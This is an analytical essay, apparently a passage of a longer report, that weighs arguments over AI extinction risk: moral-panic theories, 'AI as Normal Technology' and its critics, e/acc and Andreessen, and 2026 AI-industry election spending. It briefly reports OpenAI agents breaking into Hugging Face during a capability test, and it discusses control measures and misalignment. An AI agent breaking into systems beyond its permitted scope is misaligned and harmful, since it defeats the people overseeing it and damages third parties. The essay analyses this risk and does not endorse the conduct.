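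A government would find this advice hard to follow. It could recognize the last stage only by seeing that the fears had faded, and if the fears were justified, that might never happen. Rising fear fits the cycle, but people would also grow more afraid of a real danger as they learned about it. Grady and Castro gave no date by which the fear should have subsided, so when the warnings grew louder in September 2026, their supporters could say the peak had come late. Waiting also has the drawback Collingridge described.

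They concede that many past concerns were legitimate, and that some dangers failed to appear because society and markets adapted. In one of their examples, the American musicians' union banned its members from recording in 1942 because it feared that records would put them out of work. The union wound down the ban in return for royalties, and the musicians' fear subsided partly because they had acted on it and won these payments.

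*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) uses the same idea more cautiously. It says that people once saw portable cameras as a threat to privacy and then got used to them, and that it would not be unprecedented if "at least some" current concerns about AI faded too. This claim is easier to defend than Grady and Castro's because it leaves open which concerns will fade.

### Where AI doesn't fit the pattern

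Some fears about AI fit the pattern well. The Atlantic published an article titled "The College Essay Is Dead" in December 2022, and many parents worry that their children will grow attached to chatbots. These are worries about young people and a new medium, and Orben's account of how researchers and politicians respond probably applies to them.

*Social media and moral panics* (2020) gives a reason to expect more such scares. Earlier scholars had hoped that more varied media would let people answer back and calm a panic, but the article argues that social media on balance make people more anxious. That might help explain how fast Jacob Coxon's posts travelled, though it isn't evidence about whether he was right.

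Extinction warnings fit the pattern of a technology panic less well, mainly because much of the alarm comes from people who build AI or did the research behind it, including Hubinger, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Comics publishers did not warn that comics might destroy society. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found, as its subtitle puts it, that personal experience with a new technology "reduces the belief that it corrupts youth". Hinton and Bengio have had more experience with neural networks than almost anyone alive, so unfamiliarity can't be what frightens them. They could still be wrong, because scientists may overrate the importance of their own field, and knowing how to train an AI system doesn't make them experts on extinction.

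The third-person effect doesn't support the comparison with past panics either. People who campaigned against comics worried about what comics would do to other people's minds and rarely thought their own were at risk, whereas the outcome Hubinger estimates includes his own death.

The harm is also of a different kind. Preston feared that radio would leave children nervous and short of sleep, but there would have been plenty of time to notice and respond. With extinction, evidence that came late would be useless. This doesn't make extinction more likely, but it does make "wait and see" a worse policy for AI than it was for radio.

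AI also keeps changing in a way that comics did not. Familiarity with a technology calms people because the technology stays much the same. In 2023 Grady and Castro could reasonably object to talk of "A.I. agents" spreading disinformation, because ChatGPT only answered people who typed into it. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and people who had grown comfortable with the chatbot had learned little from it about such agents.

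How often alarms about technology have proved right is a separate question, and a list of the silliest ones can't answer it.

### A panic led by the industry

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, accept that the alarm comes largely from insiders but still call it a moral panic. They say it inverts Cohen's model, in which respectable people condemn outsiders. In their account, the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies raise the alarm, and the folk devil is an imagined superhuman machine.

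They also think this panic has a different beneficiary, the AI companies. Blaming mods and rockers drew attention away from society's wider failings, while blaming "AI" draws it away from the companies' use of power, water, labour and other people's work. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, they argue, talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like the unpredictable behaviour of a machine, when courts and regulators could have treated them as ordinary corporate negligence.

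Luccioni and LaCroix think the vagueness of the word "AI" makes this easier. Protesters' posters show killer robots alongside statistics on how much water chatbots use, as if one thing were responsible for both. They think such protesters end up feeding the companies' hype, and Vinsel said much the same of social media's critics.

In Cohen's account, editors and bishops could start a panic simply because they were shocked. Executives who frighten people about their own product need another motive, and Luccioni and LaCroix give two familiar ones, a higher market value and favourable rules. Their version of the panic argument therefore depends on the marketing argument and needs the same evidence. Their paper is theoretical and has no data of its own on whether the companies benefit from the fear.

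Thierer had already acknowledged that companies profit from fear, but the companies he described were selling protection from the danger or warning about a rival's product. An AI company that says its own models are dangerous is a stranger case, though it may also be selling a kind of protection if it claims to be the most careful developer.

The inverted theory also does little to explain fear among people outside the industry, such as Hinton and many of the academics Grace and colleagues surveyed. They might have got their fear from the executives, but Hinton and Bengio are at least as likely to have influenced the executives.

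Luccioni and LaCroix cite research which found that early fears about AI companions were often exaggerated. But they cite no such finding about extinction, and mostly assume that the danger is speculative and inflated. They also describe a moral panic spreading through society, yet call the campaigns against data centres a direct response to real pressure on electricity, water and land. These descriptions conflict, since a town that halts construction because its grid can't cope is not panicking if the pressure is real.

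## The argument that AI is an ordinary technology with ordinary risks

*AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects extinction warnings without calling them hype or panic. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the steps by which an invention comes to affect people's lives and argue that AI will have to go through them much as electricity did, so a reader who disagrees can say which step is wrong.

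In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word "normal" doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. They argue that AI is a tool, that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. This is the middle of the range of outcomes they expect, and their analysis excludes military AI.

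The essay's title is easier to remember than its argument. A review in the legal journal Jotwell calls the title "bumper-sticker-worthy" and predicts that people will misinterpret it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) complained that people hear the word "normal" and assume they know the rest. So someone who says AI is "just a normal technology" may be summarising the 15,000-word essay or only repeating a slogan. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

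### From the laboratory to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns that method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Each happens at its own pace, so a sudden leap in what AI can do in the laboratory needn't cause a sudden leap in products or their use.

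Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, factories gained little from electric power. Owners saw large gains only after redesigning their buildings around production lines, and they then had to hire and train workers differently. Each industry could learn how to make these changes only by trying them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to move even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They reviewed about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They also describe a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds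 of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in old records but was no help with a new patient.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most detailed reply. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development. It thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but that the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT right away without asking anybody. The group cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

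These figures count a doctor who tried ChatGPT once the same as one who consults it about every patient. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of counting. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The researchers who measured this use estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That would make workers about a quarter more productive while they used it, which is useful but far short of replacing them.

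The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance. It points to reports that officials may have used a chatbot to calculate President Trump's 2025 tariffs, which would have taken a single session. The government denied this, but the general point is sound, because one bad decision by a powerful person can matter more than a million emails edited with AI.

### What firms have done

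The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. About 18 per cent said yes in November 2025, and about 22 per cent said yes to the same question in July 2026. If the share kept rising by four points every eight months, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so this is only a rough estimate, but that pace would be slower than talk of everything changing in eighteen months suggests, and faster than the spread of electric power in factories.

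McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this combination, in which firms adopt the tools well before they have reorganised enough to profit from them. We would also see it if the tools weren't much good, or if the profits were about a year away.

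In his talk *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, who coined the term "criti-hype", told a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", and called this "boring even". Others find the pace extraordinary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both positions, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months but that the depth of its use "tells a more complex story". Both sides can accept these numbers but disagree about whether adoption by ordinary firms is what makes AI dangerous.

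### Why they reject a sudden takeoff

The argument for extinction risk assumes that AI systems will design better successors, which will design better ones in turn. In a "fast takeoff", this loop makes AI far more capable than human experts within months or a few years. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected such a loop to begin two to ten years later.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the loop began long ago and has been gradual. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, an account of their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, gives the example of compilers, which translate readable code into the ones and zeros a computer runs on. Compilers saved programmers a great deal of work, and programmers used the time to write better tools. AI that writes code takes this further. Understanding AI itself suggests that by the time a machine can do everything an AI researcher does, so much of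 the work may already be automatic that the last step changes little.

They also think that the outside world limits how fast an AI system can learn. A chess program can play itself millions of times in a few hours, but a driverless car has to learn in real traffic, and its makers can't safely add thousands more until the early ones have proved reliable. This process took more than two decades. Much of what people know about running a company is not written down, and finding out whether a drug works means giving it to people and waiting.

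The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. The long wait for driverless cars therefore reflects how inefficiently current AI learns, and nobody has shown that future AI must learn as inefficiently. The group agrees that progress will be gradual in the sense of having no sudden jumps, but says gradual progress can still be dangerous. It notes that "you still wouldn't want to ski down" the face of Mount Everest, which has no jumps either.

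AI companies are the hardest case for the theory of slow diffusion to explain, because they know how to use their own models and few rules stop them from doing so. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The September figures rest on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they warrant some caution. Even so, adoption has been much faster than the forty years that factories took.

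In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and answering for it if it fails. AI now does most of the writing, yet he says the number of employed software engineers is still growing. By that division, if AI did all the writing instantly and the other parts took as long as before, an engineer would finish a job in two thirds of the time and could do one and a half times as much work. Work would go much faster only if AI also took over the deciding and checking.

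It is not yet clear whether AI can do open-ended AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays in *At a glance* includes "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", from August 2026. In the study behind it, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are a small sample, and the "yet" in the essay's title allows that agents may do such research later.

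Narayanan and Kapoor's wording about self-improvement has shifted, though they have not announced a change of mind. In their original essay, they argued that AI's effects would be slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) repeated that the framework would hold "even in the face of" self-improving AI. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, and gave self-improvement as an example. He added that he wasn't very worried about it, and that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Allowing that exception is still a real concession, because self-improvement is what the AI Futures Project is worried about.

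### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scale of intelligence that people who fear superintelligence often picture, with mice at the bottom, humans some way up and a future AI far above. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. They consider AI another tool that increases people's power, and they see no useful sense in which an AI could be more intelligent than people using AI.

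Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable without limit, but they hope to stop capable systems from gaining power. Most alignment research assumes that AI will become powerful and tries to make sure it then has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead give each program access only to what it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install the equivalent of circuit breakers. They also think a business will try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly, the owner would stop using it long before anybody let it run a factory.

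Narayanan and Kapoor admit that chess shows where their argument could go wrong. A grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than to play the moves it suggests. If business or war turned out to be like chess in this respect, "people with the help of AI" would mean people approving whatever the AI suggested, and companies that kept a human in charge would lose to those that didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like that, but the AI Futures Project thinks many will be. It compares arguing over the definition of intelligence to doubting whether a jumbo jet is larger than a man because size has several meanings.

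The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is also a problem for the idea that AI earns trust step by step. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test of their hacking abilities, before any business had put them in charge of anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better isolation, which is ordinary engineering, would have prevented it. But their argument relies on companies doing that engineering properly, and OpenAI, one of the leading companies, hadn't.

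### Resilience, and attackers who don't wait

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI's effect on jobs but not their view of safety. In their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that attackers needn't go through "the slow process of organizational adoption" that firms do. Their case about misuse therefore rests on a separate claim, that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers do.

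The history of computer security gives this argument some support. Automatic tools have been better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, and anybody can download them. Defenders used the tools too, with the advantage of full access to their own systems, and software became safer. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down large websites. They expect AI to cause similar trouble, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences.

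So they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would pay experts to look for weaknesses in hospitals and power grids as well as in technology companies' products. They would guard against engineered viruses by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since someone with instructions from a chatbot still needs supplies and laboratory skill. Most of these measures would be worth having even if AI progress stopped.

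They oppose keeping powerful models out of most people's hands. The techniques for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. They also say freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only months. They concede that a few months' delay could help defenders prepare. They also concede that American governments are bad at the patient, coordinated work that their resilience plan requires, which is a serious weakness.

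A larger problem is that nobody recovers from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by calling catastrophic misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers never intended, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or it wasn't, and more observations settled the matter. They think an estimate like Evan Hubinger's 10 per cent is less well founded than the astronomers' 2 per cent, because forecasters have neither a record of similar cases nor a good model to base it on. They would therefore fund research to reduce the uncertainty but avoid drastic restrictions in the meantime.

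This is a reasonable objection to treating 10 per cent as a measurement, but a poor reason for calm. If further observations had shown that YR4 was going to hit, there would still have been several years to try to deflect it. Research on misalignment might reveal a danger much later, leaving less time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their remedies could backfire, because spreading AI widely makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't.

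### Gary Marcus's different objection

Marcus also thinks the forecasts of imminent superhuman AI are wrong, but his case is mainly about the technology itself, whereas most of Narayanan and Kapoor's would stand even if they were wrong about how capable AI will become. In a passage drafted in summer 2025 and published in March 2026, Marcus wrote that predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do whatever people can) within two or three years "don't even pass the sniff test". Large language models, he wrote, make things up, have no stable picture of the world, and can't reliably follow the rules of chess, a game at which he noted a $55 Atari console could beat a billion-dollar model.

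Parts of this list quickly became outdated. He wrote that he could find hardly any field in which these models truly acted without human help, but by September 2026 Cal Newport was complaining about agents that run for days unsupervised. But predictions of AGI within two or three years of summer 2025 don't expire until 2027 or 2028, so it is too early for either side to claim it was right.

Marcus still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that even ten or twenty years "is not a lot". He thinks exaggerated warnings gave AI companies free publicity and led officials to use unreliable systems in war, where a mistake could kill thousands or even millions of people. He also worries that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives, because they will remember the false alarms.

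Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep unreliable AI away from important decisions until it proves reliable, but Marcus thinks a defence department excited by hype may not wait. Their essay leaves out military AI, so it doesn't address his concern.

### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction already looks doubtful. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving to charity is a weak test, since people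 often do it willingly. That objection is fair, but the result should still make them less confident.

It would count more heavily against them if hospitals, banks or armies handed important decisions to AI within a year or two, without long trials, or if attackers kept gaining on defenders who had the same tools. Under their July 2026 wording, the framework holds until a discontinuity arrives. Its supporters need to say now what they would accept as a discontinuity, because otherwise they can keep calling AI normal until it obviously isn't.

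The AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed if 2035 passes without a self-improvement loop. An earlier sign would be AI companies handing most of their research to AI and finding that their models improve no faster than before. That would suggest that Narayanan is right about the deciding and the checking, and that people will remain the slow part of the process for some time. If language models became dependable without the new ideas Marcus thinks they need, he could no longer cite their unreliability as a reason to doubt that AGI is close, though he would still want governments to prepare for it.

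## Accelerationists and the political money against AI regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic limits on AI because they think the danger is too speculative to justify them. The effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, holds instead that AI development should go faster and that attempts to slow it do harm. Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, two investors who have publicized the movement, also helped fund a 2026 campaign to elect a Congress that would regulate AI lightly.

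### The founding argument

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's launch to May 2022, when a user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter and several readers asked what it was. Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing and AI at Google. In a conversation with Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that he and his friends had bonded over mocking AI safety advocates and others who they thought "seek to control our lives".

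Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starting from physics. They argue that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture energy and use it up, and that life is matter that does this well. Intelligence, in their account, helps living things find more energy, and a market economy is a larger intelligence that moves resources to whoever can use them. They conclude that people should help this process along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

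Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because what the universe tends to do may be bad for us. One reader replied under the post with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will feed other living things.

Their argument against central control is better and doesn't depend on the physics. They argue that regulators work from simple models of a complicated, changing society, with information that loses detail as it passes up the hierarchy, and that one corrupt official at the top can spoil the whole system. Markets, by contrast, try many things at once. The *Notes* cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness, and infer that rules which make everyone behave alike slow improvement.

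This argument works only if people can survive the failures, as they can with most products. If ten companies try ten ways of making a battery, nine can fail and the public still gets the tenth. But success at nine AI laboratories would help no one if the tenth built something that killed everyone.

Jezos doesn't promise that people will stay in charge, either. He calls himself a post-humanist, and the *Notes* say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which means that intelligence could move from human bodies to machines. On this point, e/acc's founders disagreed with people who warned that AI could replace humanity less about what might happen than about whether it would be bad.

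### Andreessen's case for speed

Andreessen runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, often called a16z, with Ben Horowitz. In June 2023, he argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that intelligence improves almost everything in life and that AI will give everyone more of it. He predicted that every child would have a patient tutor and every scientist an assistant. He also expected new medicines and higher wages, and thought fewer people would die in wars because generals would make better decisions.

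If that is right, delaying AI harms people. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen says that slowing AI will lead to deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His examples include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of its value. On that figure, the public bears most of the loss from a delay. But a company that receives little of the benefit of its invention may also pay for little of the damage, which is a standard argument for regulating it.

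Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would save 100,000 lives a year and a law delays it by two years. The delay would lead to 200,000 deaths, and the law's supporters should admit that. But with about 8 billion people alive, the law would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. Multiplying tiny chances by billions of people can justify almost any delay, so this calculation deserves some suspicion too. Still, accelerationists can't just point to the deaths caused by delay. They also have to argue that the risk is negligible or that the law wouldn't reduce it.

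Andreessen does argue that the risk is negligible. In the June essay he calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. Richard Seymour, at the other end of politics, makes much the same argument about a thermostat. The reply to both is that a program can do harm without wanting anything.

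His other objection is stronger. He asks what evidence would show that the warnings are wrong, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. The people giving the warnings should have an answer, but he should also say what would show him to be wrong, since his claim that people control AI as they control any other technology can be tested too. That claim became harder to defend without qualification after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

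Andreessen accepts one of the risks he discusses, which is that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He would deal with it by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence.

### Who would do the controlling

Much of his hostility to regulation is about power. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever decides what it may say will influence what everybody reads and thinks. He cites social media, where he says governments and campaigners first asked for the removal of content that nearly everyone wanted gone, then kept asking for more removals. He also thinks that because AI is only code, which anyone can learn to write from free courses, stopping it would take a world government watching every computer, which he says would leave no society to protect.

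The *Manifesto* also uses the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners will plan badly because they can't know what buyers and sellers know. It lists "existential risk", alongside sustainability and tech ethics, among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

This is a serious argument against banning AI everywhere. It is much weaker against a law requiring a handful of large companies to publish their safety tests, because such a law could be enforced without extreme measures. Andreessen's distrust of the state also has limits. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI, and he wants American governments, scientists and companies to work "in concert" to prevent it.

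### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the demand for AI regulation by comparing it to Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed drink was ruining the country. Bootleggers benefited because they could sell illegal liquor without legal competition. In his account of AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who hope costly rules will protect them from start-ups and free open source models.

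Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. He says the large banks captured the law and then grew larger. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the Prohibition story again that summer on a podcast his firm sponsors.

The story is about who profits from a law, so it can't show whether the danger is real. Andreessen himself writes that the bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". He adds that questioning people's motives isn't enough and promises to weigh their arguments. But when he discusses extinction, he questions their motives again, saying that AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that the movement has become a cult.

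Like Andreessen, the critic Alan Jacobs doesn't believe AI will kill everyone. But in his notes on Andreessen's essay, Jacobs complains that Andreessen never examines his own motives, even though he will become much richer if AI succeeds. Jacobs also followed one of Andreessen's links for people "paid to attack AI". It led to a Stanford project whose researchers had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

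Andreessen is open about his interest, and his essay ends by saying that his firm is thrilled to back AI's builders. But an investor in start-ups can profit from light rules just as a large company can profit from heavy ones, so a listener should discount what each says about regulation in the same way.

Events since 2023 have only partly fit the story. Anthropic has paid to elect supporters of stricter rules, as Andreessen would have predicted. But Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, joined Andreessen in funding the campaign against them.

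### Andreessen's rule about cascades

Andreessen's essay on Kuran and Sunstein, *Availability Cascades*, doesn't mention AI. He says that people get worked up about whatever happens to be in front of them when a cascade begins, and that they join in to sound clever and avoid being left behind. Because many important subjects never set off a cascade and many trivial ones do, he says you can't judge a topic's importance "by the presence, or size, or absence" of one.

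He says nearly everyone tries to start cascades, including the news media, politicians, activists, professors and start-up founders. He calls the founders availability entrepreneurs because their job is to put their product at the front of people's minds. He says his own post is an attempt to start a cascade about cascades.

By this rule, the speed with which Jacob Coxon's warning travelled in September 2026 is not evidence about whether AI will kill anyone. The same rule applies when Andreessen's June 2023 essay calls technology panics a "social contagion". He partly accepts this, writing that a moral panic may start from a legitimate concern, but he adds that panics are irrational by nature and inflate the concern. As with Thierer's technopanics, he can't know that without an estimate of the danger itself.

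The rule also applies to his own side. The *Manifesto* asks readers to "become our allies" and ends with a list of "patron saints" to read, beginning with Beff Jezos and bayeslord. If it won over a million people, that would not be evidence that acceleration is safe. Likewise, if the founders his firm invests in do what he says founders do, a cascade of enthusiasm for AI might show only that they were good at marketing.

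His rule is slightly too strong, because a subject sometimes comes to people's attention for a good reason. Some people who passed on Coxon's warning in September had probably read about the attack on Hugging Face in July. A cascade that begins with an event carries a little information about that event, even if most people who join later add none.

### The committees and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) lists the PAC's largest named donors. Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Lonsdale and another investor, Ron Conway, also contributed. An affiliate called Think Big supports Democrats,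 another called American Mission supports Republicans, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors.

Leading the Future said its network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, though the main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates who favoured a single national approach to AI regulation over differing state laws. Meta separately planned to put $20 million into a California committee and $45 million into another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state elections.

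Some of the donors clearly like e/acc. Lonsdale interviewed Verdon in *Ep 76* of his podcast and presented the movement as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements". But a donor may simply want one national set of rules instead of fifty state ones, and can give to the committee without sharing e/acc's belief in following the will of the universe.

On the other side, Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run it, and Carson says that Leading the Future forced them to act. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026. Scripps News (2026) later reported that Public First Action, the group's advocacy arm, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Andreessen would presumably call Anthropic a bootlegger, funding sincere advocates of regulation because it stands to profit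 from the rules. Anthropic might say that it believes in the rules, and the donation is consistent with either motive.

### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. Other politicians noticed when Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, including $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio who was sceptical of cryptocurrency.

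The AI group's equivalent target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law on AI transparency. He was running for Congress in a safe Democratic district in Manhattan, so the June primary would effectively decide the seat. According to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit (2026), Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35, with most votes counted.

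Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several reasons to doubt that industry money decided the result. Lasher was the favourite from the start, with endorsements from the district's long-serving congressman and the state governor. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to help Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Some people also thought the attacks made Bores better known. Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, so AI money alone can't explain why he lost.

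In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" interested in the seat that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

### Why the win rates mislead

Both groups claimed success after the November elections. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress (about 85 per cent) had won when NDTV Profit published the count, with two races still undecided. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (about 59 per cent) won.

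These percentages are weak evidence of what the money did, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were likely to win anyway. In May, Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) described the group as supporting front-runners in solidly Republican states. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of the 48 had a 97 per cent chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 25 per cent chance. We would then expect about 41 winners even if the group's advertisements changed no votes.

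Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which summarises a report in Wired. The most expensive loss was that of Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Reports put the spending on her by Leading the Future and a closely linked committee at between $4.1 million and $4.8 million. Aaron Flint also lost, in a Montana district that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described in April as reliably Republican.

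But Republicans lost all over the country that night, so these defeats don't show that the money was useless. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Sherrod Brown himself returned to the Senate after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

In a safe seat, money can make a difference in the primary. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that the two largest AI political networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat in North Carolina, narrowly won her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from Public First. She may owe her seat to that money, but one narrow win isn't enough to tell. A better test would compare close primaries where the groups spent heavily with similar ones where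 they didn't.

Politicians who benefit from this spending also don't always agree with the funders. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, has called for "federal guardrails".

### Changing beliefs or raising the price

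Leading the Future's advertisements often don't mention AI. In Texas the group praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In New York it attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left because of that work, and pointed out that Lonsdale, a founder of Palantir, was one of the group's donors.

Voters learned nothing from these advertisements about whether AI is dangerous, so the advertisements are unlikely to have persuaded them that it is safe. But they could still affect what politicians are willing to say. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks the group wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". A congressman who privately worries about AI may avoid the subject after seeing the $8 million spent against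 Bores. If some of his colleagues took his silence to mean that he isn't worried, and concluded that there is nothing to worry about, a reputational cascade would have turned into an informational one.

Leading the Future wouldn't need the second step. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Forty-one senators could therefore block a bill, whether they think AI is harmless or are just afraid of the advertisements.

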